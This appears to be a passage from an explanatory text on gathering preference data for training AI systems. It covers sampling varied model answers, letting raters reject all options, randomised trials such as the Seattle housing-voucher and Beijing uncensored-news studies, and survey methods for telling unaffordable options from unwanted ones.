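A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, while people's scores were centred near the balanced point and spread in all directions. The models matched 41% of people's preferences in the sense that only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

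The 41% figure excludes every time someone picked Llama's default answer, so it does not mean that most people dislike what models normally write. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The researchers had good reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the selected answers, which gave that side two of the four answers.

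Chance also affects the figure. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned one of the two dimensions. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have five or six choices left, or about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random three times on each dimension would score 0.5 or more on both only about 40% of the time. People presumably didn't pick at random, but some of the spread in their scores is probably noise. Noise matters in training data too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

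The study's stronger evidence is about the sets of answers people chose from, and it does not depend on how they chose. Averaged across models, a set of four answers written by a model in the usual way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time.

### Asking for answers that differ

The usual way to get four answers is to run the same prompt four times with some randomness in the choice of words. More randomness did not reliably produce a wider range of values. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional. The chance of at least one in a set of four is then

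1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%

To raise this to 60%, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt, which is too many for a rater to compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to be included. Their version needs only a prompt that instructs one model to write four answers together and make them reflect a range of values, but doesn't name the values. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

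In one test prompt, a user was procrastinating and wanted to chat. GPT-4o's four ordinary answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four answers together, one suggested working on the task for just five minutes, and another replied that life isn't all about productivity. A rater's choice between those two reveals more about the rater than a choice among the four ordinary answers, which are too similar to reveal much.

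How similar models' answers seem depends on the measure. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier research that had found striking similarity. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas counted as similar under that research's threshold, partly because answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues avoid the threshold problem by counting the values that answers express, but their counts depend on GPT-4o classifying the values correctly.

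### What four training methods learned

Wider menus are useful for training only if a model can learn more from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and three sets of answers: independent answers from one model, independent answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one model. GPT-4o played the part of a rater who always preferred a particular value. The researchers then tried four ways to teach that preference to two Llama models:

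- Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate preferred answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score best.

The table shows how often the smaller model's answers were more traditional than the original model's, after training towards traditional values. A result of 50% means the smaller model learned nothing.

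| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |

Negatively correlated answers from one model beat the answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four values, four methods and two models. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where the result fell from 49% to 43%. Negatively correlated answers helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which models already express by default. When all the answers lean towards the same values, the chosen and rejected ones differ too little for the model to learn anything from them.

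GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and graded the retrained models, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values as GPT-4o labels them. Its labels matched the researchers' about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. The mismatches matter less when comparing the three sets of answers, because GPT-4o graded all three.

The researchers then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Each conversation began with three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, and later turns had four negatively correlated ones. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same set of answers, so differences between their choices cannot come from being offered different answers. But all the raters needed some English, and many over 55 struggled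 with the software.

### What wider answers leave out

The researchers chose the two value dimensions in advance, after a pilot with about 200 people in each country. They found that ordinary sampling misses even these two broad dimensions. They describe this negative result as stronger than their positive one, because they did not test whether the method helps with many other kinds of preference. For example, a rater without a car may dislike all four answers because they only suit car owners, and car ownership has nothing to do with either dimension. GPT-4o's instructions also linked survival values to ethnocentrism and low trust, so they may be a poor fit for someone who wants a cheap, practical present for a niece.

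The method also needs a model that can still express other views when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of questions about cultural values. The models soon favoured that side by default, and with more training they became worse at taking the other side even when told to. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognise which answer matched the requested view, and extra training on recognition restored much of the lost ability. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not show how much ability ordinary chatbots have lost. Still, the results give developers a reason to measure the range of views in each new model's answers before using those answers to collect preferences.

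Showing raters a wider set of answers does not mean they have more options in life, since they may be unable to do most of what the answers suggest. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to learn varied preferences, and it does not measure how free anyone is to act on them.

### Letting raters reject every answer

A rater may want none of the answers, however varied they are, and a forced choice hides this. Suppose two answers are worth 2 and 1 to a rater, and having neither is worth 0. In the choice model used for menu logs, with β at 1, she picks the better answer 73% of the time. She picks the better one just as often if the answers are worth −1 and −2, although she would rather have neither. With a "none of these" option, she would choose it about 9% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

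Some developers let raters reject both answers but then discard those items. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let raters mark "Neither response is valid", but removed every item that received even one such mark. This may make sense for a dataset meant to teach a model which of two answers is better, but it deletes the cases in which raters found neither answer valid. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) keeps such cases. It adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero, so that real models' scores reflect whether their answers are good enough as well as which is better. A button for ties is useful too. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing raters to pick between equally good answers distorts what a system learns about the strength of their preferences.

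The best evidence on how people use such a button comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. Visitors voted "both are bad" 17.1% of the time. If the site had forced a choice, those votes would have counted as preferences for answers the voters had rejected.

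For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters whom the researchers could follow over time, and changes in the prompts or the website did not explain the rise. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. People seem to have become harder to satisfy as AI improved, although we can't tell from the votes whether they raised their standards or read the answers more closely. A low rate of "none of these" may therefore mean that raters have never seen anything better.

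Developers can correct for this drift by including some of the same pairs of answers in every round. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

People also choose "none" for reasons unrelated to the options. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) asked 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. When "none" was available, more than a fifth chose it every time, and people with less education chose it more often. Those who chose it may have disliked the programmes or found the comparison too difficult. A developer who counted every "none" as a missing option could therefore conclude that the options were poor when the form was confusing.

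Veldwijk and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice first and then offering "none". Chen and colleagues also recommend a separate question about whether an answer is acceptable. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used the two-step format because people may otherwise pick "none" to save effort. The second question may reduce accuracy only slightly, since *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* found no significant difference between the preferences people showed with and without a way to opt out.

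### A space for the missing answer

Raters who choose "None of these" show that an answer was missing, and a free-text field lets them say what it was. Few people complain that a list is incomplete if they can pick something from it. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an earlier experiment on what people value in a job. Almost everyone who saw five answers picked one of them, but when others answered in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer outside the five.

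In the pilot for the Community Alignment study, people who liked none of the answers could describe the one they wanted. An ordinary "other" box also collects such suggestions, but it doesn't show whether anyone else wants the same thing. Salganik and Levy's wiki surveys show each new suggestion to later participants, who vote on it against the existing ones. New York's city government started one with 25 ideas for a greener city, and the public added 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from the public, including a proposal to let ships in port plug into the electricity grid. On average, the public's ideas scored lower than the city's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so more of them reached the top. The participants were volunteers, so the scores do not represent all New Yorkers.

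Developers could do the same with preference data. A rater who rejects every answer would write a sentence about what is missing, a model would draft an answer to match, and later raters would see it alongside the others. Someone would still have to screen the suggestions, as New York's officials did when they left out 220 of the 464 as duplicates or inappropriate. Developers should record any omissions in the menu log's filtered-out field.

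## Randomly giving some people more options

A rater who writes in a missing answer tells the developer what she would like to read. It is harder to find out whether people would use an option missing from their own lives, such as a class or a flat, because someone has to supply it and see what they do. Giving it to whoever asks would reveal little, since those people already want it. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the option and who doesn't. The two groups are then alike on average, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the option.

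In the restricted town, for instance, an experimenter could give a free seat on an evening bus to half of the 80 residents who could not attend the evening class.

### Designing the experiment

The experimenter has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. The option to add. Residents with no way to get to the class need transport, so a bus seat gives them something that another advertisement for the class would not.
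2. The unit to randomise. This is usually the person. If people are likely to share the option, as neighbours might share a lift, it is better to randomise households or whole streets.
3. The arms, which are the groups that get different treatment. One arm gets no change, one gets access only, and one gets access with help or encouragement. Help could mean someone who fills in the enrolment form. Encouragement could be a small payment for attending the first lesson.
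4. The outcome. Riding the bus and enrolling in the class are different outcomes, since people might take the bus to visit friends. The experimenter should pick the main one before seeing any results.
5. The follow-up period. It should last well beyond the end of any help or encouragement, so that curiosity has time to wear off.

The experimenter then compares everyone in one group with everyone in another, including people who never used the options they were given. Comparing only those who used them would bring back the original problem, because people choose whether to use an option.

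The pattern of take-up across the arms gives clues about why people had not used the option before, but each pattern has more than one explanation.

| Take-up rises | Likely explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| With access alone | People wanted the option and lacked it | The offer was a novelty, or people took it as a recommendation |
| Only with information | People did not know about the option | The information persuaded them, or they wanted to please the experimenter |
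| Only with practical help | People wanted the option but could not manage to use it | The helpers steered them towards it |
| With temporary encouragement, and stays up | People had underestimated the option | They formed a habit, or needed a push through a tedious first step |
| In no arm | People are not interested | A barrier remained that no arm removed, or the experiment was too small or too short |

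The bus could easily produce the last pattern. Many of the 80 residents work night shifts, so a free seat changes nothing for them. An experimenter who saw empty seats and recorded a lack of interest would repeat the error in the log.

### The Seattle housing voucher trial

Housing vouchers from the US government pay part of the rent for low-income families. In Seattle and King County, 76% of families with vouchers live in areas where children from poor families have had below-median chances of moving up the income scale. Areas with better records and similar rents are often nearby. A system that learned from these families' addresses would infer that they prefer to live where they do.

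*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in two trials with 712 families, all with a child under 15. It defined high-opportunity areas as roughly the third of neighbourhoods where children from low-income families grew up to have the highest incomes as adults.

In the first trial, 425 families received vouchers they could use anywhere in their housing authority's area. About half also got help from a "navigator", who spent an average of six hours on each family. Navigators helped only with moves to high-opportunity areas. They explained which areas had good records, helped with applications, found flats, talked to landlords and paid deposits and fees.

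Without a navigator, 15.4% of families moved to such an area, compared with 53.2% with one. About 87% of families in each group found somewhere to rent with the voucher, so the programme affected where they lived but had no visible effect on whether they could use the voucher.

The families' earlier opinions did not predict well where they moved. In a survey before the trial, 119 families did not feel good about moving to any of the high-opportunity districts the researchers named. Of these families, 9.1% of those without a navigator moved there, compared with 53.4% of those with one. Among families who had felt good about such a move, the share who moved with a navigator was also 53.4%.

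The second trial, with 287 families, separated the parts of the programme:

| What families got in addition to the voucher | Cost per family | Share who moved to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 12.5% |
| Information and money for moving costs | $340 | 21.4% |
| The same, with limited help from a navigator | $630 | 26.3% |
| The full programme | $2,690 | 53.3% |

Most of the effect therefore depended on intensive, personal help with the search. Information and money together raised the share by 8.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With about 70 families in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 21-point rise, so the trial does not rule out that information and money help.

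Interviews with 251 of the families help explain the result. Many had little time to search and expected landlords to turn them down. One mother wrote a "rental résumé" explaining each of the four bad marks on her credit record, and a leasing company accepted her in return for a larger deposit. Fewer than 3% of families said the programme's benefit was learning that better areas existed. In terms of the five questions about an option, these families had the option and knew about it, but could not use it.

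The navigators may instead have steered families towards areas the researchers favoured. No arm offered the same help for a move to any neighbourhood, so the trial cannot show where families would have gone if every move had been equally easy. Later results are evidence against strong steering. After three years, among families who had found a home and kept their vouchers, 58.6% of those in the navigator arm lived in a high-opportunity area, compared with 22.4% of the others. In interviews with 130 families after they had moved, 64% of the navigator arm and 46% of the control arm were very satisfied with their neighbourhood, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). But moving is expensive and disruptive, so staying is weaker evidence that families were content than it would be if moving were easy.

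### Free internet access for students in Beijing

China blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get around the block with special software. Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities for *The Impact of Media Censorship* and set aside 331 who already used such software. They gave two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to a premium service worth $25 a month. They also encouraged a random two-thirds to read foreign news, so some students got the encouragement without the access.

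Access alone had little effect on what students read. Only 53% activated the software, despite six reminders. The delivery method probably doesn't explain this, because 86% of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service through the same channels activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the software's active users regularly read foreign news. Active users also had better English, more experience abroad and richer families than the rest, so comparing them with students who had no access would have been misleading.

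The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites, during which students' reading did not change. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week and stayed high for the remaining 14 months of the experiment, after the payments had stopped. Encouraged students with active subscriptions read the site about five times as long as those who had received access alone, a difference of 4.4 minutes a week. The pattern is the same in the version Chen and Yang published in 2019.

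Chen and Yang attribute the lasting rise mainly to students having underestimated foreign news until they tried it. The encouraged students came to trust foreign outlets more and were willing to pay 34% more for uncensored access. The researchers acknowledge that habit, or a one-off mental hurdle to visiting such sites, could also explain the rise.

When the free period ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew, compared with 21% of those who had received access alone. The second group read hardly any foreign news, so most of them presumably wanted the software for other things, such as Google or YouTube. A developer who measured only renewals would have missed most of the effect on reading, and one who measured only news reading would have wrongly concluded that free access was worth nothing to the second group.

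Logs from Seattle and Beijing would look alike, since both would show an option that people had and seldom used. Giving people information changed little in either city, but different remedies worked. The Seattle families needed someone to help them with landlords and paperwork, while the Beijing students needed a reason to try the option once. Researchers who ran only a no-change arm and an access arm would have concluded that both groups were mostly uninterested.

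The same applies to an AI assistant that lists evening classes and records who enrols. Listing a class is like the information arm in Seattle. If the assistant also filled in the form and wrote to the organiser about a late start after work, it would be closer to a navigator, and take-up could be much higher. Developers who build both versions can randomly assign users to them and learn how much of the apparent lack of interest is due to the effort of enrolling.

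### Random videos in a live feed

For years, developers of recommender systems have shown people randomly chosen items, mainly to correct their logs. For an early dataset, Yahoo asked 5,400 people to rate ten random items each. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did the same on a much larger scale in Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users.

The researchers sampled 7,583 videos and removed advertisements and other spam. Each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of the selected users, it had a fixed chance of replacing one video in the list with a random one from this pool. In just over two weeks, 27,285 users received 1,186,059 random videos, about 43 each. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

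Every video in the pool had the same chance of appearing, so the responses cover videos that the recommender would not have picked, and a model can be trained on them without inverse propensity weighting. But the pool was tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the same users' ordinary feeds over a month. The researchers also dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, so the data over-represent heavy users.

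Gao and colleagues wanted unbiased data for testing recommenders. Their method widens the range of items that may appear on a menu, but it doesn't lengthen the menu, because each random video replaced another. It also doesn't give anyone more options, since the videos were already on the app.

Showing people unfamiliar items can, however, affect what becomes available later. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, investigated this on a short-video platform with billions of users by testing exploration, the deliberate showing of items whose appeal is uncertain. An ordinary experiment randomises only users, so both arms draw on the same videos. If exploration helps a new video find an audience in one arm, the other arm's recommender can start recommending it too, which shrinks the difference between the arms.

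The researchers, all at Google, therefore randomised videos as well as users. For example, a group of 5% of users would see only the 5% of videos assigned to that group. The exploration arm reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Each video lost access to these slots after a set number of positive responses, and the researchers measured how it did from then on. In the exploration arm, 58.5% more videos went on to get over 1,000 positive responses within a week. At higher thresholds, measured over three months, the increase was about 50%.

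In a separate four-week test, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time, although nobody was told that anything was missing. The researchers estimated satisfaction using a model that predicts survey answers. The test measured the effect of removing options, and the researchers caution that the roughly linear relationship they found may not hold for much larger catalogues.

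### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

When an experimenter adds options inside a system that is still learning, both the experimenter and the system learn from the results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) describes what happened when a large Chinese short-video platform tried to get its users to sleep.

For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. It made a random 10% of users eligible for the promotion, and ranked the videos higher for them between 1 and 5 a.m. until they had received one. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 eligible users and 100,000 others. At least one of these videos appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the eligible users and 2.3% of the others.

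Eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to "forced exploration". Suppose the recommender estimates a user's interest in celebrity videos at m, while her true interest is θ. Changing the feed has costs, so in their model the recommender changes it only if the new data shift its estimate by more than some threshold Δ:

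ω × |θ − m| > Δ

The recommender gives the new data a weight ω, from 0 to 1. If it rarely shows her celebrity videos, it gets little data about them and ω stays small. For example, let m be 0.5, θ be 0.9 and Δ be 0.1. With ω at 0.1, the estimate would move by only 0.04, so the feed would stay the same. If the campaign produces enough data to raise ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2, to 0.7, and she would get more celebrity videos after the campaign ends.

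The feeds changed in this direction. Over the following eight weeks, recommendations included a larger share of games, anime and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of books and current affairs. The closer a category was to celebrity entertainment in users' earlier feeds, the more its share tended to grow.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The reminders may have worked as advertisements or made people fonder of the app. Luo and colleagues argue against the second possibility because the campaign did not change how long people spent on live streams, but they cannot fully rule it out. As their model predicts, the shift towards celebrity videos was largest among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A direct test would add two arms in which the recommender could not learn from the campaign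 week, one with reminders and one without. If the reminders raised night use just as much in those arms, users' own reactions would be the cause.

This result is a reason to be careful about using take-up as a training signal. A recommender that treats extra viewing as success will count a person who watches videos at 3 a.m. as having gained an option she lacked, even if she says the next day that she wishes she had slept. Luo and colleagues measured use of the app and leave open the effect on users' welfare. A developer who adds options at random should therefore decide in advance whether the resulting behaviour may enter the ordinary training data. It is safer to store it separately until people have said whether they were glad to have the option.

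### How many people an experiment needs

The number of people needed in each arm depends mostly on the size of the effect. If take-up is p₁ without the new option and p₂ with it, a standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the option has no effect. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a rise in take-up from 10% to 15%,

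n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The experiment needs about 680 people in each arm, or 1,360 in total. Each further option tested against the same control arm adds another 680, so ten options would take about 7,500 people.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. If half the people with a new option never notice it, a rise from 10% to 15% becomes a rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the number of people needed goes up to about 2,500 per arm. Testing many options also produces false positives. With 20 useless options and a 5% threshold, on average one will appear to work. Dividing the threshold by 20 solves this, but detecting the original rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 1,300 people per arm.

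A small trial can detect a large effect. About 21 families per arm would have been enough to detect a rise as big as the one in the first Seattle trial, but detecting the 8.9-point effect of information and money would have taken about 275 per arm, nearly four times as many as the second trial had. The restricted town is too small for almost any such test. If 40 residents got a bus seat, 40 did not, and four of the 80 enrolled, all four would fall in the same arm about one time in nine even if the bus made no difference. Four enrolments among residents with a seat and none among the others would therefore be weak evidence that the bus helped.

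The cost per person varies even more. Providing navigators to an arm of 680 families would cost about $1.8 million, at $2,690 per family. That excludes the extra rent subsidy for better areas, which Bergman and colleagues put at about $17,600 over seven years for each family in the navigator arm that found a home. By contrast, showing someone a random video only takes up one place in their feed. It makes sense to test many menu changes this way and save expensive trials for options that people have already said they lack.

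### Objections to adding options at random

Experimenters can add only options that they think of. Even KuaiRand's random videos came from a pool that the researchers had assembled. Experimenters can partly fix this by asking people which options they lack, through interviews or the free-text boxes used with raters. A mother in the Seattle control arm told interviewers that she had wanted someone to sit with her at a leasing office and explain the paperwork. She had asked the housing authority, which did not offer this. An experimenter could offer that help in the next arm. Asking still misses options that nobody involved has come across, but a feed that includes some random items will turn up a few of those.

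A more serious worry is that encouragement may create the preference it seems to reveal. Paying students to read a newspaper could get them into the habit even if they had no hidden wish to be informed. Chen and Yang have some evidence that habit alone doesn't explain the reading. Encouraged students read more in weeks when the site carried more news that Chinese outlets had left out, and 157% more than usual in the week of the Panama Papers leak, which suggests that they wanted the censored news. Encouragement without access had almost no effect, so the newsletters and quiz questions alone probably don't explain the results.

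None of this proves that the students had the preference before the experiment, and proving it may be impossible. People can stop wanting what seems out of reach, so the lack of a stated wish beforehand is also weak evidence. Developers can avoid part of the problem by not rewarding a system when people use options because the system encouraged them to. Otherwise the system will earn more reward by pressing people to use options than by making options available.

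An average effect also doesn't show which people were affected. If having a navigator never discouraged a family from moving, the first Seattle trial implies that about 15% of families would have moved to a high-opportunity area anyway, 38% moved only because of the help, and 47% did not move even with it. Of the 118 families in the navigator arm who moved, about 34 would have done so without help, but nobody can tell which. An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Among people who had not used the video app at night in the week before the sleep campaign, night use may have fallen by about 2%, although this result is only marginally significant.

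For small, repeatable choices, an experimenter can learn about individuals by randomising many times for the same person, as KuaiRand did with 43 videos per user. This isn't possible with a house move, so a learner should treat the result of an experiment on moving as a probability for similar people, and ask the person concerned.

Effects can also spread from one arm to another. In Beijing, if a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. On the video platform, all users share parts of one recommender, so data from the sleep campaign may have changed the control group's feeds. Spillovers like these make the arms more alike, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

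Competition for a limited supply can instead make the measured effect too large, as it would have if families with navigators had taken flats that control families would otherwise have rented. Bergman and colleagues found no sign of this, since control families moved to high-opportunity areas at about the usual rate for the region. Experimenters can measure spillovers by giving the option to a larger share of people in some places than in others, much as Chen and Yang compared dormitory rooms with different numbers of participants. Such a comparison still can't predict what would happen if everyone had the option. Bergman and colleagues warn that neighbourhoods might change if many more families moved.

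Finally, taking an option away when the experiment ends may harm people who have come to rely on it. The Beijing students lost free access after 18 months, although Chen and Yang let them renew at a discounted $4.50 a month. On Sen's view, even students who had stopped using the software lost some freedom. The Seattle design avoids most of this problem because the families kept their vouchers and homes after the navigators left. If an option must end, experimenters can announce the date at the start, offer a cheap way to continue, and give the control group the option afterwards. When there isn't enough for everyone at once, a lottery is also a fair way to decide who goes first.

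Consent matters more as the stakes rise. In Seattle, researchers asked eligible families to take part, and 90% agreed. Kuaishou inserted its random videos without telling users, which may be tolerable for a short video but would not be for a job or a home. The availability record should also include the date each person lost the option. Without it, people who stopped using something because they lost access will look in the training data like people who no longer want it.

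## Asking people what they wanted but could not have

An experiment on a single option can take months and require hundreds of people. Asking is much quicker, because someone who did not enrol in an evening class can often explain in a few seconds that she works nights. Poverty researchers have asked large samples such questions for decades, so there is good evidence on how people answer them and when the answers mislead.

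### From two questions to a deprivation score

In a British study published in 1979, the sociologist Peter Townsend measured poverty partly by counting what people went without, such as a refrigerator, a week's holiday or a cooked breakfast most days. David Piachaud objected two years later that some people choose to go without such things. McKnight, Bucelli and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the UK Material Deprivation Measures*, trace today's usual method to that objection. Interviewers ask whether a person has an item and, if not, whether she can't afford it or doesn't want it. Only an item she can't afford counts as an "enforced lack". Mack, in *Consensual method*, adds that public opinion determines which items are necessities, an approach that began with a British survey in 1983.

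Researchers turn the answers into a score in five steps:

1. Choose items that most people regard as necessities. For the latest British list, McKnight and colleagues started with 103 candidates, cut them to 35 after holding focus groups, and tested those in a national survey in 2022.
2. Ask each person which items she has.
3. Ask why she lacks the others.
4. Score 1 for every item she cannot afford and 0 for everything else.
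5. Add up the scores and compare the total with a threshold. The European Union's current indicator has 13 items and counts a person as deprived if she cannot afford at least five.

A single answer can change whether someone counts as deprived. Under an older European indicator, people counted as deprived if they could not afford at least three of nine items. A woman who could not afford a car, a washing machine or a week's holiday met that threshold. If she said instead that she didn't want a holiday, she scored two and no longer counted as deprived, although she had the same things.

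### Labelling an option that a user did not take

An AI assistant could ask the same question about a class that a user saw and did not join. But the survey question makes people choose between being unable to join and not wanting to, and both may be true of someone who works nights. On Sen's view, losing even an unwanted option is a loss of freedom, so a developer who cares about freedom needs to know both whether the user could have joined and whether they wanted to. The developer can find out with two separate questions.

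| Could you have gone? | Would you have liked to? | What to record | How a learner can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Declined | As evidence of what she likes |
| No | Yes | Held back | As evidence of interest, and a reason to look for a class she can get to |
| No | No | Unavailable and unwanted | As weak evidence of what she likes; the option still counts as missing |
| Yes | Yes | Not taken up | As a reason to ask what got in the way |

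The form also needs a button for "I hadn't noticed it", and the record should stay blank when someone doesn't answer.

If a person says she could not have taken an option, a learner should remove it from the menu. Otherwise the learner will make the same error as the robot in the supermarket and treat a class that clashes with her shift as one she turned down.

The poverty surveys come closer to measuring freedom than recommender logs do, but their designers wanted to count poor households, not to train software. The designers also had to decide how much to trust the answer "I don't want it".

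### McKay's criticism and Hick's test

In *Poverty or preference*, McKay (2004) analysed two British surveys from 1999 and found that some social groups were more likely than others to say they lacked a necessity by choice. Older people more often said they did not want the things they lacked, despite having lower incomes than younger people. McKay also objected that this method counts people as poor only if they feel poor.

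Families who could not afford two or more necessities always had some items that the public considered non-essential, and often had many. McKay concluded that these families lacked necessities because they preferred to buy other things, not because they were poor. That conclusion is open to doubt, since a family may have bought those things before its income fell or received them as gifts. McKay also found that counting everything people lacked, whatever the reason, was about as reliable as counting only what they could not afford, though open to similar criticisms.

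If older people understate what they lack, an AI system trained on their answers will learn that they have few unmet wants, and may offer them less.

*Poverty, preference or pensioners?* (Hick, 2013) tests whether it is worth asking people if they lack an item because they cannot afford it. Using data from the British Household Panel Survey, it compares an index of these enforced lacks with an index of all lacks. It compares them on reliability, meaning how well the items in an index agree with each other, and validity, meaning how well the index agrees with separate signs of hardship.

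The index of enforced lacks was more reliable, and it was also more valid when Hick compared it with how deprived people felt and with most of the more objective measures. It did worse on ill health under both of Hick's statistical methods, and on income under one of them. Hick attributes these exceptions at least partly to age, because people in poor health or on low incomes tend to be older.

The agreement with people's own sense of deprivation is weak evidence against McKay, since someone who plays down her hardship will probably do so in both answers. The objective measures are better evidence. The two papers are compatible. Asking for a reason gives a better picture of the whole population but still understates deprivation among older people. Developers should check the answers separately for each age group, because answers that are accurate overall could still be badly wrong for one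 group.

### Reasons other than money

One remedy is to offer more reasons. In May 2008, interviewers for the UK's Family Resources Survey began giving pensioners eight reasons to choose from instead of two. The old question had no accurate answer for someone who could afford a holiday but was too ill to travel. *Using the new Family Resources Survey question block to measure material deprivation* (McKay, 2010) analysed the first 11 months of answers, in which people could give several reasons. Pensioners who did not take a holiday away from home most often blamed their health (1,146 mentions), followed by lack of money (891). Holidays being too much trouble had 506 mentions, and not wanting one had only 238. Health was also the most common reason for not going out socially once a month, with more than twice as many mentions as money.

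McKay then checked which reasons were linked to low income, after removing disability benefits from the income figures. Lack of money had the strongest link, and health and disability were also quite strongly linked. The link was typically weakest for people who said an item was unwanted or irrelevant. This suggests that most people who say they don't want something are not simply hiding poverty, although some may be. Measures that counted several reasons as deprivation tended to match people's income and savings better than measures that counted few.

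The survey now uses one standard list of reasons for people of all ages, as McKnight and colleagues recommended. An assistant that asks about evening classes could use its own list, including cost, working hours, distance, health, caring for someone, having nobody to go with, and not being interested.

### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

A longer list of reasons does not help if people gave up hope of something long ago and so sincerely believe they don't want it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that has narrowed to what the person believes is possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the version Jon Elster set out in 1983, known as "sour grapes" after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, people don't notice the change, which relieves the discomfort of wanting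 something they can't have.

Sen was concerned with how adaptation affects measures of welfare. Someone who has long carried a burden may overlook it, and her satisfaction then makes her life look better than it is. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, gives an example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, lacked a reliable supply of clean water but seemed to feel no anger about it. After a government programme began to raise their awareness, they started asking officials for clean water and electricity. Nussbaum argues that people's existing wishes are therefore a poor guide to what a society owes them, and proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have.

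Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, looked for adaptation in yearly survey data on about 1,300 Swiss-born citizens from 2006 to 2010. They compared people who had similar current incomes and lacked the same number of items, but had spent different numbers of years in poverty. Each extra year in poverty reduced by 12.8% the odds that people blamed a lack of money for what they lacked, so five years roughly halved the odds (0.872⁵ = 0.50). When the researchers counted everything people lacked, whatever the reason, the effect was only 0.6% a year.

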